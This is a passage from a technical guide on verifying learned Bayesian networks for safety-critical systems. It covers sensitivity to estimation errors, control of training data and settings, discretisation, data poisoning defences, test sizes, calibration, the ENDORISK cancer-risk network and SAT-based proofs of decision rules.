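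| Learned entry | Allowed range if the output is 90% | Allowed range if the output is 60% | Records needed for the 60% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39–61% | 45–55% | 370 |
| 10% | 6.5–15% | 8.3–12% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.63–1.6% | 0.82–1.2% | 9,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.06–0.16% | 0.08–0.12% | 92,000 |

The common wisdom is therefore a poor guide for many safety applications. Failures, fires and false alarms are rare, so their probabilities are small and the data contain few examples to estimate them from. The outputs that need most care are often the uncertain ones near a decision threshold. For the pump's sparse row, moving from the BDeu estimate of 0.005 to the upper bound of 0.53 multiplies the odds by about 240, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing. A specific network may still be far more robust than the theorem guarantees, but the developer has to calculate the sensitivity functions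 to show this.

### Several errors at once

All the checks so far change one entry and leave the rest at their learned values. In practice, every learned entry is slightly wrong at the same time. Suppose the smoke sensor's false alarm rate of 0.10 also came from 50 records, 5 of them with a false alarm. With smoke reported and no flame, the fire detector gives these results:

| Flame sensor reports a fire | Smoke sensor's false alarm rate | Probability of fire | Alarm |
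|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.6% | silent |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 15.8% | silent |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 15.8% | silent |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 27.2% | sounds |

Both altered values are inside their 95% Wilson intervals. Varying either entry across its interval, with the other fixed, would never raise the probability of fire above 18%, so both one-at-a-time checks would pass.

One remedy is to draw many random tables from the Dirichlet posteriors and repeat the query for each. If only these two entries are uncertain and each has one added count per state, the probability of fire exceeds 20% in about 4% of draws. Another remedy is to find the worst case within a set of intervals. With the other entries fixed, the output only rises or only falls as one entry increases, so the worst case has every entry at one end of its interval. *BayesL* allows several table changes within a single query, so a developer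 could use it to check each combination of ends against the requirement. Ten entries have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The intervals must also be wider than usual, because twenty 95% intervals with independent errors all contain the correct values only about 36% of the time. Each would need a confidence level of about 99.75% to give 95% overall.

Errors within a single table are easier to analyse than errors across several. In the fire alarm network, when there is smoke and people are leaving, the probability of tampering is 2.87%. Chan and Darwiche asked what would bring it down to 1%. Changing several entries in the alarm's table together can do this, but changing any one of them can't, so a one-at-a-time analysis would wrongly suggest that the table is irrelevant. Finding such combinations within one table takes little more computation than the one-at-a-time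 analysis, but the computation grows with the size of each additional table.

A full sensitivity function for *n* entries needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ constants, which soon becomes impractical. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, avoid this by giving each uncertain entry a probability distribution and calculating how much it contributes to the variance of the output *f*. They use two measures, called Sobol indices:

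$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathrm{E}_{\setminus i}[f]\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]},\qquad S_i^T=\frac{\mathrm{E}_{\setminus i}\big[\mathrm{Var}_i[f]\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

The subscript *i* refers to variation in entry *i* alone, and \\*i* to variation in all the others. The first index measures the entry's own contribution, and the second adds its joint effects with other entries. The algorithm adds each uncertain entry to the network as an extra parent of the variable concerned, compresses the enlarged tables and then runs exact inference.

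They applied the method to a network learned from 30,985 survey responses about the Covid-19 pandemic, with 55 uncertain entries. The ranking by sensitivity value agreed only moderately with the ranking by the second index (correlation 0.46). For one entry, the second index was almost 14 times the first, so nearly all of the entry's influence came from combinations with other entries. The average computing time ranged from 0.35 to 13.4 seconds across eight networks with 11 to 70 variables, so it is no longer a good reason to analyse only one entry at a time in networks of this size.

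But the settings in these experiments would not suit a safety application. Every uncertain entry had the same variance, 0.02, whether its row held thousands of records or four. A probability below about 2% can't have a variance that large, so this setting can't be used for most rare failures. The developer should instead give each entry a distribution that reflects the records in its row. The method allows this for two-state variables, but for variables with more states it can treat only one entry per row as uncertain. The indices are most useful for deciding where more records would best reduce the uncertainty. Because they measure variance, an entry with a low index could still push the probability of fire across the 20% threshold. The developer needs the random draws or the worst-case search to check this.

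## Data, settings and learning software as inputs to be controlled

Changing the training data, the settings or the learning software can change what a learned network does. A different set of 50 recorded fires could change the flame sensor's entry from 0.90 to 0.30. Raising the BDeu weight from 1 to 10 increased the pump's failure probability in its sparsest row from 0.005 to 0.04. Two hill-climbing programs that break ties differently can return different graphs from the same data.

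In conventional development, people review the source code, keep it under version control and rebuild the product from it. To rebuild a learned network, the developer needs the data, the settings and the learning software. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, point out that DO-178C's objectives for configuration management (identifying every item, controlling changes to it and archiving it) do not depend on the technology, so developers can apply them to learning data too. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise is not very informative for a learned network. In one neural network that Dmitriev et al. mention, a single randomly chosen input exercised all of the code.

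DO-178C's rules for data files loaded alongside the program require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical only for small, simple sets of parameters. The two-sensor fire detector would be simple enough, with only four combinations of readings to check. A network with dozens of inputs has far too many combinations, so its developer must control the data, settings and software used for learning as well as test the resulting network.

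| Input | What to record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, dates and conditions of collection; every exclusion and transformation; a digital fingerprint of the final file | Whether the records match conditions in service, and whether the labels are right |
| Settings | Every value, including defaults, bin boundaries, column order and random seeds; every run, including rejected ones | Whether small changes alter decisions, and whether anyone used the test data to choose a value |
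| Learning software | Versions of the program, its libraries and the operating system | Whether independent software gets the same result |

### Records that no longer match the system in service

Douthwaite describes a fault-diagnosis network for an autonomous aircraft, learned from faults recorded during flight trials. The network passes its tests and at first works well in service. Then the aircraft ages or moves to a new climate, its parts start to fail in different proportions, and the network begins to give wrong diagnoses.

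Suppose in the trials, loose sensors caused nine vibration warnings for every one caused by a worn bearing. After a warning, the network gives a 10% probability of a worn bearing. If bearings wear out nine times as often in a dusty climate and nothing else changes, the correct figure is 50%. As with the tray fires, records held back for testing would not reveal the error. The developer should therefore list the conditions the data cover, such as age, climate, load and maintenance schedule, and compare them with the conditions expected in service. Somebody also needs to track the proportion of each fault after release.

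The way people select and label records can cause similar errors. Douthwaite suggests auditing how maintenance crews log faults. If crews log only six in ten faults, the network will learn 60% of the true fault rate. An independent inspection of a random sample of aircraft would reveal the underreporting. Differences between sites also matter. An operator that replaces parts early may appear to have more failures, and one hospital's patients may differ from another's in age, ethnicity or wealth.

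Random labelling errors inflate the recorded rate of a rare event instead of cancelling out. If 1% of machines fail and 5% of outcome entries are wrong, the data will show a failure rate of about 5.9%, and most of the recorded failures will be false.

Such errors also damage the graph. When Constantinou and colleagues combined missing values, wrong values, merged states and hidden variables in the same data, the accuracy of the learned graphs fell by 30% to 37%. Missing and wrong values did the most harm, possibly because they affected every variable, while merged states and hidden variables affected at most about a tenth.

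### A bin boundary that hides a hazard

Many learning algorithms accept only variables with a limited number of states, so developers divide continuous measurements into bins (discretisation). Douthwaite's example is a heart rate recorded as low, normal or high. A network using these bins cannot distinguish a high rate from a dangerously high one. Adding bins can help, but too many can make the network less accurate. A developer could instead model the heart rate with a normal distribution, but in the standard framework such a variable cannot have children with discrete states.

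Consider a machine that should shut down when its probability of failure within the hour reaches 20%. The developer has 1,000 hourly records:

| Temperature | Hours | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 °C | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 90–110 °C | 280 | 7 | 2.5% |
| Above 110 °C | 20 | 12 | 60% |

If the network has only two bins, "normal" and "high", the result depends on the boundary between them:

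| Boundary | Hours in "high" | Failures in "high" | Learned probability of failure | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 °C | 20 | 12 | 60% | shuts down |
| 90 °C | 300 | 19 | 6.3% | keeps running |

With the boundary at 90 °C, the machine keeps running at any temperature. Inspecting the graph would not reveal this problem, because BIC keeps the arrow from temperature to failure in both cases. Testing on new records sorted into the same bins would not reveal it either, because failures would still occur in about 6.3% of "high" hours, as predicted. To detect it, the developer has to compare the predictions with the original temperatures.

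Automatic binning can cause the same problem. One common method puts equal numbers of records in each bin, so with three bins, the top one would contain about 333 hours and have a failure rate of about 5.8%. *Gene Regulatory Network Reconstruction Using Bayesian Networks* describes a method that fits the number of bins to each variable's distribution but enforces a minimum bin size for some variables. A minimum size is sensible for estimating probabilities, but setting it at 5% of the records would force the 20 hottest hours into a bin with milder ones. Chen, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2015), in *Learning Discrete Bayesian Networks from Continuous Data*, show how to learn the bins and the graph together. This removes some arbitrary choices, but the boundaries still come from the data rather than the hazard analysis. It seems safer to fix a boundary wherever the hazard analysis identifies one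 and let the algorithm choose the rest.

Discretisation can also add false arrows. Suppose outdoor temperature affects oil pressure only through engine temperature. Given the exact engine temperature, outdoor temperature and oil pressure are independent. If engine temperature is recorded only as "hot", the engine was probably hotter on warmer days, so outdoor temperature still helps predict oil pressure, and an algorithm may link them directly. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, warn that applying ordinary independence tests to binned data can lead to wrong conclusions. They propose a test that uses the binned values to infer whether the underlying continuous variables are independent.

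According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, binning can make independence tests more stable in very small samples, but the tests then often miss weak, nonlinear dependences. In a simulated example from *CGBayesNets*, binning reduced a network's AUC from 99.3% to 72.6%. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The simulated data came from the type of network that the software assumes, which probably made the method without binning look better than it would on real data.

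### Missing, withheld and corrupted records

Suppose that the machine's temperature sensor cuts out in 10 of the 20 hottest hours, that 6 of those 10 hours end in failure, and that the logger writes −999 each time. Software that treats −999 as a temperature will put those hours in the "normal" bin, which will then have 20 failures in 990 hours. When the sensor cuts out in service, the network will give a 2% probability of failure. Making "missing" a separate state would give the correct 60%, though from only ten records. Constantinou and colleagues did this because most of the algorithms they tested do not accept empty cells.

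People may also corrupt data on purpose. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* finds that a few contaminated cases are enough to corrupt the structure learned for a typical small network. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) covers Bayesian inference in general and finds that an attacker can corrupt chosen conclusions, while barely affecting others, just by deleting and repeating true records. A check of average accuracy could easily miss such damage. *Deception by Omission* (2023) examines attacks that bias a learned causal graph by withholding true values.

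Verifying that each record is genuine does not show whether any are missing. A digital fingerprint reveals changes made after the developer received the file, but not records left out before then. To detect missing records, the developer can compare the number of records with an independent source, such as orders for spare parts. This comparison also helps protect against accidental deletions. If 1,000 records include only two defective machines, both of which failed, a routine script that deletes outliers could remove all the evidence that the defect is dangerous.

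*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* proposes two layers of defence. The first flags new data that would change the learned network, and the second flags individual records that conflict with the existing network. A record of a genuine but rare failure may also conflict with the network, and may be exactly the data it should be learned from, so a person should investigate flagged records before anyone deletes them.

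*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that Bayesian decisions can be surprisingly easy to flip by altering the data, and that developers can use the same methods to audit robustness. In the fire detector example, the flame sensor reported in 45 of 50 fires, and the alarm stays silent when only the smoke sensor reports. Changing nine of the 45 reports to misses would make the alarm sound in that case, as would adding 12 copies of missed-fire records or deleting 32 detected-fire records. If a single record could change a safety-related decision, the developer should check that record by hand.

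### Settings and the test data

Developers easily overlook settings they never changed. For example, Constantinou and colleagues note that GOBNILP allows each variable at most three parents by default. With that setting, it can't return the correct graph if a failure has four direct causes. The record should therefore include the defaults.

Choosing settings by their results on the test data makes those results unreliable. Suppose a network must detect at least 95% of hazardous cases and the test data contain 40, so it must detect 38. If its true detection rate is only 90%, it has about a 22% chance of passing by luck. A developer who tries 20 settings, each with a true rate of 90%, has a more than 99% chance that at least one will pass, if their errors are independent. In practice, similar settings lead to similar errors, so the chance is lower, but it still increases with every extra attempt.

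Developers usually divide the records into three sets, one for learning, one for choosing settings and one for a final test that is run once. Bin boundaries are settings too, so the developer should not use the final test records to choose them. All records from one machine should go into the same set, or the test will partly measure how well the network fits machines it was trained on. If the network fails the final test and the developer changes it, the next test needs new records.

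Even an untouched test set can share a flaw with the training data. Douthwaite retells a possibly apocryphal story about an American project whose neural network for detecting camouflaged vehicles did well in the developers' tests but badly in tests run by others. The developers had photographed camouflaged vehicles on cloudy days and uncamouflaged ones on clear days, so the network had learned to identify the weather. At least some of the final test data should come from a different place or team.

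### Qualifying the learner or checking its output

Aviation standards do not exempt learning software from assurance just because it usually stays on the developer's computer. O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* defines a software tool as a program that people use to help develop, transform, test or analyse something, and learning software fits that definition. DO-330 is the companion to DO-178C on tool qualification, which means producing evidence that developers can rely on a tool. According to Rapita Systems, DO-330 has five qualification levels, which depend on how the developer uses the tool and how critical the software is.

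AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* states that a tool almost always needs qualification unless someone verifies its output in some other way. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* lists three categories of tool. The first covers tools that could insert an error because their output becomes part of the airborne software. Learning software whose tables go into the product appears to belong in this category. Whether it needs qualification then depends on whether other checks would catch its errors.

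For many learners, such checks are feasible:

- **Counted tables.** A second program, written separately, can recount the records and compare every entry. This is practical even for the 71,890 independent numbers in Pathfinder, the medical network.
- **Tables from expectation-maximisation.** Independent code can run one more round and confirm that the figures stay the same.
- **Hill-climbing graphs.** Independent code can score the graph and every graph that differs by one arrow, and none of them should score higher. For a network with 37 variables, there are at most 1,332 to check.
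- **PC graphs.** A different statistics package can repeat the tests that led PC to keep or remove each link.

These checks can detect programming errors, but neither they nor qualification can establish that the graph is true. A hill-climbing program that works exactly as specified can still leave out the arrow from a rare defect to machine failure.

For a single network, checking the output seems better than qualifying the learning tool. Douthwaite found that existing standards give inadequate guidance on qualifying tools for Bayesian networks, and a research library may lack the requirements and tests needed for qualification. The checking programs are also shorter and easier to review than the learner. Qualification makes more sense when a company builds many networks with one tool, or when a check would take as much work as the learning.

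The same question applies to the scripts that prepare the data and run the tests. If a script puts −999, a code for a missing value, in the "normal" bin, the learner and the recounting program will both use the wrong bin, and their results will agree. The independent check therefore has to start from the original records.

### Library defects, random seeds and repeatable runs

Some of the programs that Constantinou and colleagues tested ran out of memory, exceeded a six-hour limit or stopped with an unknown error. Developers notice these failures, so they are less dangerous than a defect that produces a plausible but wrong network. Developers can look for such defects by reading the library's list of known bugs, running the learner on small data sets with answers worked out by hand, and comparing two independent implementations. PC-Stable suits this comparison because the links it finds do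 not depend on column order, so two correct versions with the same test and threshold should find the same links.

Other algorithms use random numbers and may give a different network on each run. Constantinou and colleagues ran one of them, RFCI-BSC, ten times in each experiment and averaged its scores. A developer usually has to release a single network, so somebody must choose a run. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes a run repeatable, but the result may still depend on the seed chosen. The developer should repeat the learning with, say, 20 seeds and check whether any safety-related decision changes. Choosing the seed with the best test result is another way of tuning on the test data.

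A good final check is to have an engineer who did not build the network rebuild it from the archived inputs. The new probability tables should match the originals to within a tolerance agreed in advance. Small differences can arise even with a fixed seed, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. When two graphs have almost equal scores, a rounding difference could change which one the algorithm selects.

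### Learning again from new data

New data can change any part of the network. If the graph stays fixed and the records are complete, only the table rows with new records change. If values are missing, expectation-maximisation may change many other rows too. If the algorithm relearns the graph, arrows such as the one from the rare defect can appear simply because there are more records. Douthwaite warns that developers still have to evaluate the network as a whole, even when they can estimate each table separately.

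An orderly way to re-verify the network is to change one input at a time:

1. Run the old data and settings through the current software. If this doesn't reproduce the released network, the software has changed.
2. Check the new records as thoroughly as the old ones, and make sure that none of them are in the test set.
3. Learn from the new data with the old settings, then compare the graphs and tables.
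4. Compare the decisions of the old and new networks for every combination of inputs. If there are too many, use every case named in a safety requirement and a large sample of others.
5. Explain each changed decision, and repeat the safety tests on the whole network.

Suppose that the fire detector's developer obtains records of 50 fires in the building where the system operates, and the flame sensor reported in only 15 of them. Using these alone gives an entry of 0.30, while pooling them with the 50 tray fires gives 0.60. The alarm still sounds at 20% and the extinguishers discharge at 90%:

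| Sensors reporting | Tray fires only (0.90) | Pooled (0.60) | Building fires only (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 94%, discharge | 91%, discharge | 84%, alarm |
| Flame only | 31%, alarm | 23%, alarm | 13%, silent |
| Smoke only | 8.6%, silent | 27%, alarm | 40%, alarm |
| Neither | 0.26%, silent | 1.0%, silent | 1.8%, silent |

Learning from the building fires alone changes one table entry and three of the four decisions. The old network sounds the alarm whenever the flame sensor reports, and the new one does so whenever the smoke sensor reports. In this building, the new network's alarm would miss 20% of fires instead of 70%, but it would sound falsely on 10% of fire-free readings instead of 5%. The extinguishers would never discharge automatically.

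The pooled network would miss only 14% of fires, but false alarms would rise to 14.5% of fire-free readings. Its entry of 0.60 reflects an equal mix of tray and building fires, which does not match the fires in this building. More data is therefore not always better, so the developer needs to justify keeping the old records. Whichever network the developer chooses, the earlier evidence on missed fires, false alarms and thresholds no longer applies.

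## Testing and proving the behaviour of the finished network

Testing a finished network means running it on cases with known outcomes and counting its mistakes. Tests can reveal that the learned tables are wrong for the real world, but only in situations that the test set contains. A proof checks a stated rule against every combination of inputs that the network can receive, but it assumes that the tables are right. A learned network therefore usually needs both testing and proof.

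### How many failure-free tests are enough

Suppose a requirement allows a wrong decision in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. The developer tests the network on held-out records, which nobody used for learning or for choosing settings, and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent tests without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

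$$0.999^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

About 3,000 independent failure-free tests therefore support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the required rate gives the approximate number of tests. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,300. The developer should choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives the network extra chances to pass.

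A network that only just meets the requirement will probably fail such a test. Even a network with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The tests must also be independent. If 3,000 hourly records come from only 30 machines, and the network tends to get all of a machine's records right or all of them wrong, the records may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. Thirty tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

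Even with independent tests, this method bounds only the average failure rate. If 1 machine in 10,000 has a dangerous defect, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 randomly chosen machines include no defective one. A network that misjudges every defective machine and no others would then pass. Testers would correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 1 machine in 1,000, but they would not discover that it fails on every dangerous one.

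The developer needs a separate test, with its own pass criterion, for each situation in the hazard analysis. For the fire detector, these situations might include a smouldering fire, welding near both sensors, and a fuel fire after the smoke sensor has failed. Showing at 95% confidence that the system responds correctly at least 95% of the time takes 59 failure-free trials. Raising the required success rate to 99%, at the same confidence, takes 299. Replaying the same readings 59 times doesn't count, since a fixed network with exact inference will make the same decision each time. Each trial has to be a separate fire or welding job, real or realistically simulated, because the aim is to estimate how often such events produce readings that lead to the wrong decision.

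Scenario results should be kept out of the overall failure rate, since the developer has deliberately made rare situations common.

### Calibration and errors within groups

When people use a network's probabilities directly, the developer has to test those as well as the decisions. In a well-calibrated network, for example, events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the network ranks cases, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. In the fire detector, halving would lower the probability of fire given a flame report alone from 31% to about 15%, and the alarm would not sound.

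The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. For rare events, it looks good even when the predictions are useless. If 10% of patients have a disease, predicting a 10% risk for every patient gives a score of 0.09.

A network can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease, and 100 of them have it. If 20 of those 100 are among the 500 younger patients and 80 are among the 500 older ones, the correct risks are 4% for the younger group and 16% for the older. The developer should repeat the calibration check for each site, age group, sensor condition or other group in which a hazard could be more likely.

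### ENDORISK, a learned network tested in several hospitals

ENDORISK estimates the risk that endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, has spread to the lymph nodes. It uses information available before surgery and is meant to help doctors and patients decide whether surgeons should also examine the nodes. Removing nodes can cause lasting harm, but a patient whose cancer has spread undetected may miss out on further treatment.

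*Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model* (Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network built from the records of 763 patients at 10 European hospitals. The developers first drew a graph from expert knowledge and a literature review. They then used hill-climbing and tabu search to learn 500 graphs from bootstrap resamples, and considered including any link that appeared in more than 70% of them. No link to age or body mass index passed that threshold, so they left both variables out. Only 215 patients had a value for every predictor, and the developers used the network to estimate the missing values. Values estimated this way follow the dependences already in the graph, so they are unlikely to reveal a dependence that the graph lacks.

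The finished network has nine inputs: the tumour's grade, four protein markers, and four other clinical results, including the level of CA-125 in the blood. With no inputs entered, it estimates the risk of metastasis at 8.6%. For a patient with a grade 2 tumour, a positive result for one of the protein markers, abnormal cells in a cervical smear and raised CA-125, its estimate is 77.7%.

The developers tested ENDORISK on 446 Norwegian patients whose lymph node status was known, and tested only its survival predictions on 384 Dutch patients. Other teams later applied it to their own patients. Vinklerová, Ovesná and colleagues (2022), in *External validation study of endometrial cancer preoperative risk stratification model (ENDORISK)*, did so in Brno in the Czech Republic, and Grube, Reijnen and colleagues (2022), in *Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients*,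 in Tübingen in Germany. These are the results for metastasis:

| | Norway | Brno | Tübingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 446 | 226 | 247 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Metastases predicted | about 53 | 31 | 21 |
| Metastases observed | 52 | 41 | 20 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Brier score if every patient gets the group's average risk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The AUC was similar everywhere, but in Brno the network predicted only about three-quarters as many metastases as were observed. Chance could explain the shortfall, since the 95% interval for the ratio of predicted to observed cases ran from 0.49 to 1.03. However, Vinklerová and colleagues found that the network underestimated risk mainly in patients with high-grade or advanced tumours. Grade 3 tumours made up 38% of the Brno cases, compared with 17% of the development cases with a known grade. The AUC for five-year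 survival varied more, from 0.82 to 0.86 in the Norwegian, Dutch and Brno groups but only 0.70 in Tübingen.

Grouping patients by predicted risk gives a more detailed check of calibration:

| Predicted risk | Metastases in Norway | Metastases in Tübingen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 of 24 | 1 of 67 |
| 1–5% | 4 of 225 (1.8%) | 0 of 89 |
| 6–15% | 14 of 84 (17%) | 7 of 57 (12%) |
| 16–25% | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
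| Above 25% | 25 of 70 (36%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence. With 24 patients and no metastases, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 11.7%, the same as the average risk in the whole Norwegian group. The evidence for a 5% cut-off is much stronger. Of the 249 Norwegian patients below it, 4 had metastases, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6%.

Reijnen and colleagues describe these 4 patients in 249 as a false-negative rate of 1.6%. The term more often means the share of metastases that a test misses, which here is 4 of 52, or 7.7%. A patient below the cut-off can use the first figure to judge her own risk, but a hospital also needs the second to know how many metastases it would miss by not operating on the nodes of such patients. The two figures can be much further apart. At a cut-off of 10% in Tübingen, only 3.7% of the patients below it had metastases, but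 they accounted for 7 of the 20 metastases, or 35%.

The Norwegian test was also narrower than its size suggests, because CA-125 was missing for 88% of the patients and the lymph node scan result for 72%. A Bayesian network can still calculate a risk without these inputs, so the test was a realistic check of how the network performs when they are missing, but it gave only weak evidence of how the network uses them.

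*ENDORISK-2*, published by Lombaers, Reijnen and colleagues in October 2025, added two genetic markers to the original network, along with a preoperative scan of how deeply the tumour has grown into the wall of the womb. Only 102 development patients had had this scan, so the researchers calculated its probability table from accuracy figures in published reviews. The AUC for metastasis was 0.85 in Brno and 0.86 in Tübingen, similar to the original network's. But none of the Tübingen patients had the new scan result, and 442 of the 581 Brno patients lacked the genetic markers. Both hospitals had tested the original network, so their patients were not a completely new test set.

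For low-grade tumours and a 10% cut-off, the update has false-negative rates of 4.3% in Brno and 2.2% in Tübingen. Lombaers and colleagues compare these with a rate of 4% for sentinel node biopsy, in which surgeons remove only the first nodes that the tumour drains into. Tübingen had only 20 metastases, so missing one would be 5%, and the 2.2% can't be the share of metastases missed. If the biopsy figure is the share missed, as is usual, the two rates measure different things. The update was less reliable for high-grade tumours, where up to 16.7% of patients below some cut-offs had metastases.

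The update's developers also reversed two arrows to match how tumours progress, and the predictions stayed about as accurate. Tests of predictions therefore provide little support for the developers' causal interpretation of the arrows.

Radboud University Medical Center's trial, *Individualised Endometrial Cancer Risk Stratification by Bayesian Prediction Model (ENDORISK)*, is now enrolling patients to test whether the network improves decisions. It will compare patients counselled using ENDORISK with earlier patients who received standard care, 735 women in all. The outcomes include survival, quality of life and how many women choose to have their lymph nodes examined. The trial does not assign patients at random, so other changes in care could affect the comparison.

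### Checking every possible input

ENDORISK is small enough for a developer to check every set of inputs it accepts. It requires the tumour grade, at least three of the four protein markers and at least one of the four other clinical results. This allows 3 × 48 × 80 = 11,520 different sets of inputs, far more than the number of patients in all these studies. A computer could calculate the risk for each set and list, for example, every case in which a higher tumour grade lowers the risk. Larger networks have too many combinations to check one by one, so they need a different method.

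*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, by Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, translates a network's decisions into Boolean logic:

1. The developer selects an outcome with two states and the probability at which the decision changes.
2. Software compiles the network into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that asks for one input at a time and ends in yes or no. The diagram gives the same decisions as the network but no longer contains any probabilities.
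3. The software rewrites the diagram as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of simple statements joined by "or", and every clause must be true.
4. To check an if-then rule, the software adds the rule's conditions and the *opposite* of the required decision.
5. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make every clause true, searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample to the rule. If there is none, the rule holds for every input.

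In the two-sensor fire detector example, let *A* mean that the alarm sounds, *F* that the flame sensor reports and *S* that the smoke sensor reports. With the tables learned from tray fires and an alarm threshold of 20%, the alarm sounds exactly when the flame sensor reports. The clauses "not *A*, or *F*" and "*A*, or not *F*" express this. To check the rule "if the smoke sensor reports, the alarm sounds", the software adds the clauses *S* and "not *A*". The solver finds a solution in which *S* is true and *F* and *A* are false, which is the smouldering fire that the network misses.

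With the tables learned from the building's own fires, the alarm sounds exactly when the smoke sensor reports. The clauses are now "not *A*, or *S*" and "*A*, or not *S*". Adding *S* and "not *A*" contradicts the second clause, so the clauses have no solution, which proves the rule.

A proof of this kind applies only to the network as learned. For the tray-fire network, the solver would also prove that the alarm sounds whenever the flame sensor reports, and for the building-fire network it would find a counterexample. Both results would be correct, but the developer would still need evidence from the building to decide which tables describe it.

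A proved rule also covers some missing inputs. If an input that the rule doesn't mention is missing, the network outputs a weighted average of the probabilities it would give for each possible value of that input. If all of those are above the threshold, so is the average.

The method can also check monotonicity, which here means that the decision changes at most once as an input increases. The software makes three copies of the network's clauses, requires the input to rise from one copy to the next, and looks for decisions that go yes–no–yes or no–yes–no. Sparse data can cause such patterns. For example, a network that shuts a machine down at a 20% probability of failure might have learned probabilities of 1% at low temperature, 25% at medium and 5% at high, because the data contained very few hours at high temperature. The check would find that this network shuts the machine down at medium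 temperature but keeps it running at high temperature. But a network that shut the machine down only at low temperature would pass, because its decision also changes just once. The developer needs an if-then rule as well to rule this out.

Monotonicity is hard to check in large networks. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) found the exact problem to be computationally demanding in general and proposed an approximate algorithm instead. The SAT method is exact, but compiling the network can take a long time:

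| Network | Variables | Time to compile | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 2 seconds | 0.0003 seconds |
| Child | 20 | 4.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 37 | 220 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Win95pts (printer faults) | 76 | 280 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

Compilation time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but the developer only has to compile each version once, however many rules there are to check.

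Stepka and colleagues also learned ten networks from credit records and checked them against 11 rules about which applicants should count as creditworthy. On held-out records, all ten were between 68% and 72% accurate. One network satisfied seven of the rules, and five networks satisfied none. The most accurate network satisfied only one rule. Accuracy alone would not have shown a developer how differently these networks behaved. The network that satisfied seven rules failed a monotonicity check: for a certain type of applicant, its decision changed and then changed back as the applicant's assets increased.

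A proof gives a rare combination of inputs the same weight as a common one, unlike an average over test records. This is useful for hazards, but some counterexamples may be combinations that can't occur, such as a pump running without power. An engineer therefore has to review the counterexamples before anyone changes the network.

### Checking probabilities and independences

The SAT method treats a 21% and a 99% probability of fire alike, since both are above the alarm threshold. *BayesL* keeps the probabilities, so it can check requirements on them directly. These are examples of its queries for the tray-fire network:

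| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the probability of fire at least 20% when only the smoke sensor reports? | No (it is 8.6%) |
| Would it be at least 20% if the flame sensor detected only 30% of fires? | Yes (it would be 40%) |
| When only the smoke sensor reports, is a fire or no fire more probable? | No fire |
| Does the graph make the two sensors independent, given whether there is a fire? | Yes |

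The software answers the first query by adding a node that is true exactly when the smoke sensor reports and the flame sensor does not. It then uses ordinary inference to calculate the probability of fire given that this node is true, and compares the result with 20%. For the second query, it changes the table entry in a temporary copy of the network and adjusts the rest of the row to match. The last answer depends only on the arrows, so it would still be "yes" in the building where welding sets off both sensors.

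In tests on networks with 5 to 1,041 variables, most queries took less than a second. The slowest were queries for the most probable combination of values for several variables. One such query on the largest network, a medical one, took 152 seconds. Another, for the most probable values of all the remaining variables, ran out of memory with exact inference.

BayesL can't yet express expected harm, so developers have to combine probabilities with the severity of outcomes outside the language. They should copy results directly from the tool's output into their evidence to avoid discrepancies like the one in the medical example in *BayesL*, where the text gives the probability for one query as 0.1 but the results table gives 0.01.

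Neither method checks how a network's properties change over time. The taxiing monitor described earlier has a copy of its variables for each time step, which makes it a dynamic Bayesian network. *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) studies how to check whether two variables in such a network stay independent at every step or eventually become dependent. It covers independences that follow from the network's graph and those that hold only because of the exact numbers in its probability tables.

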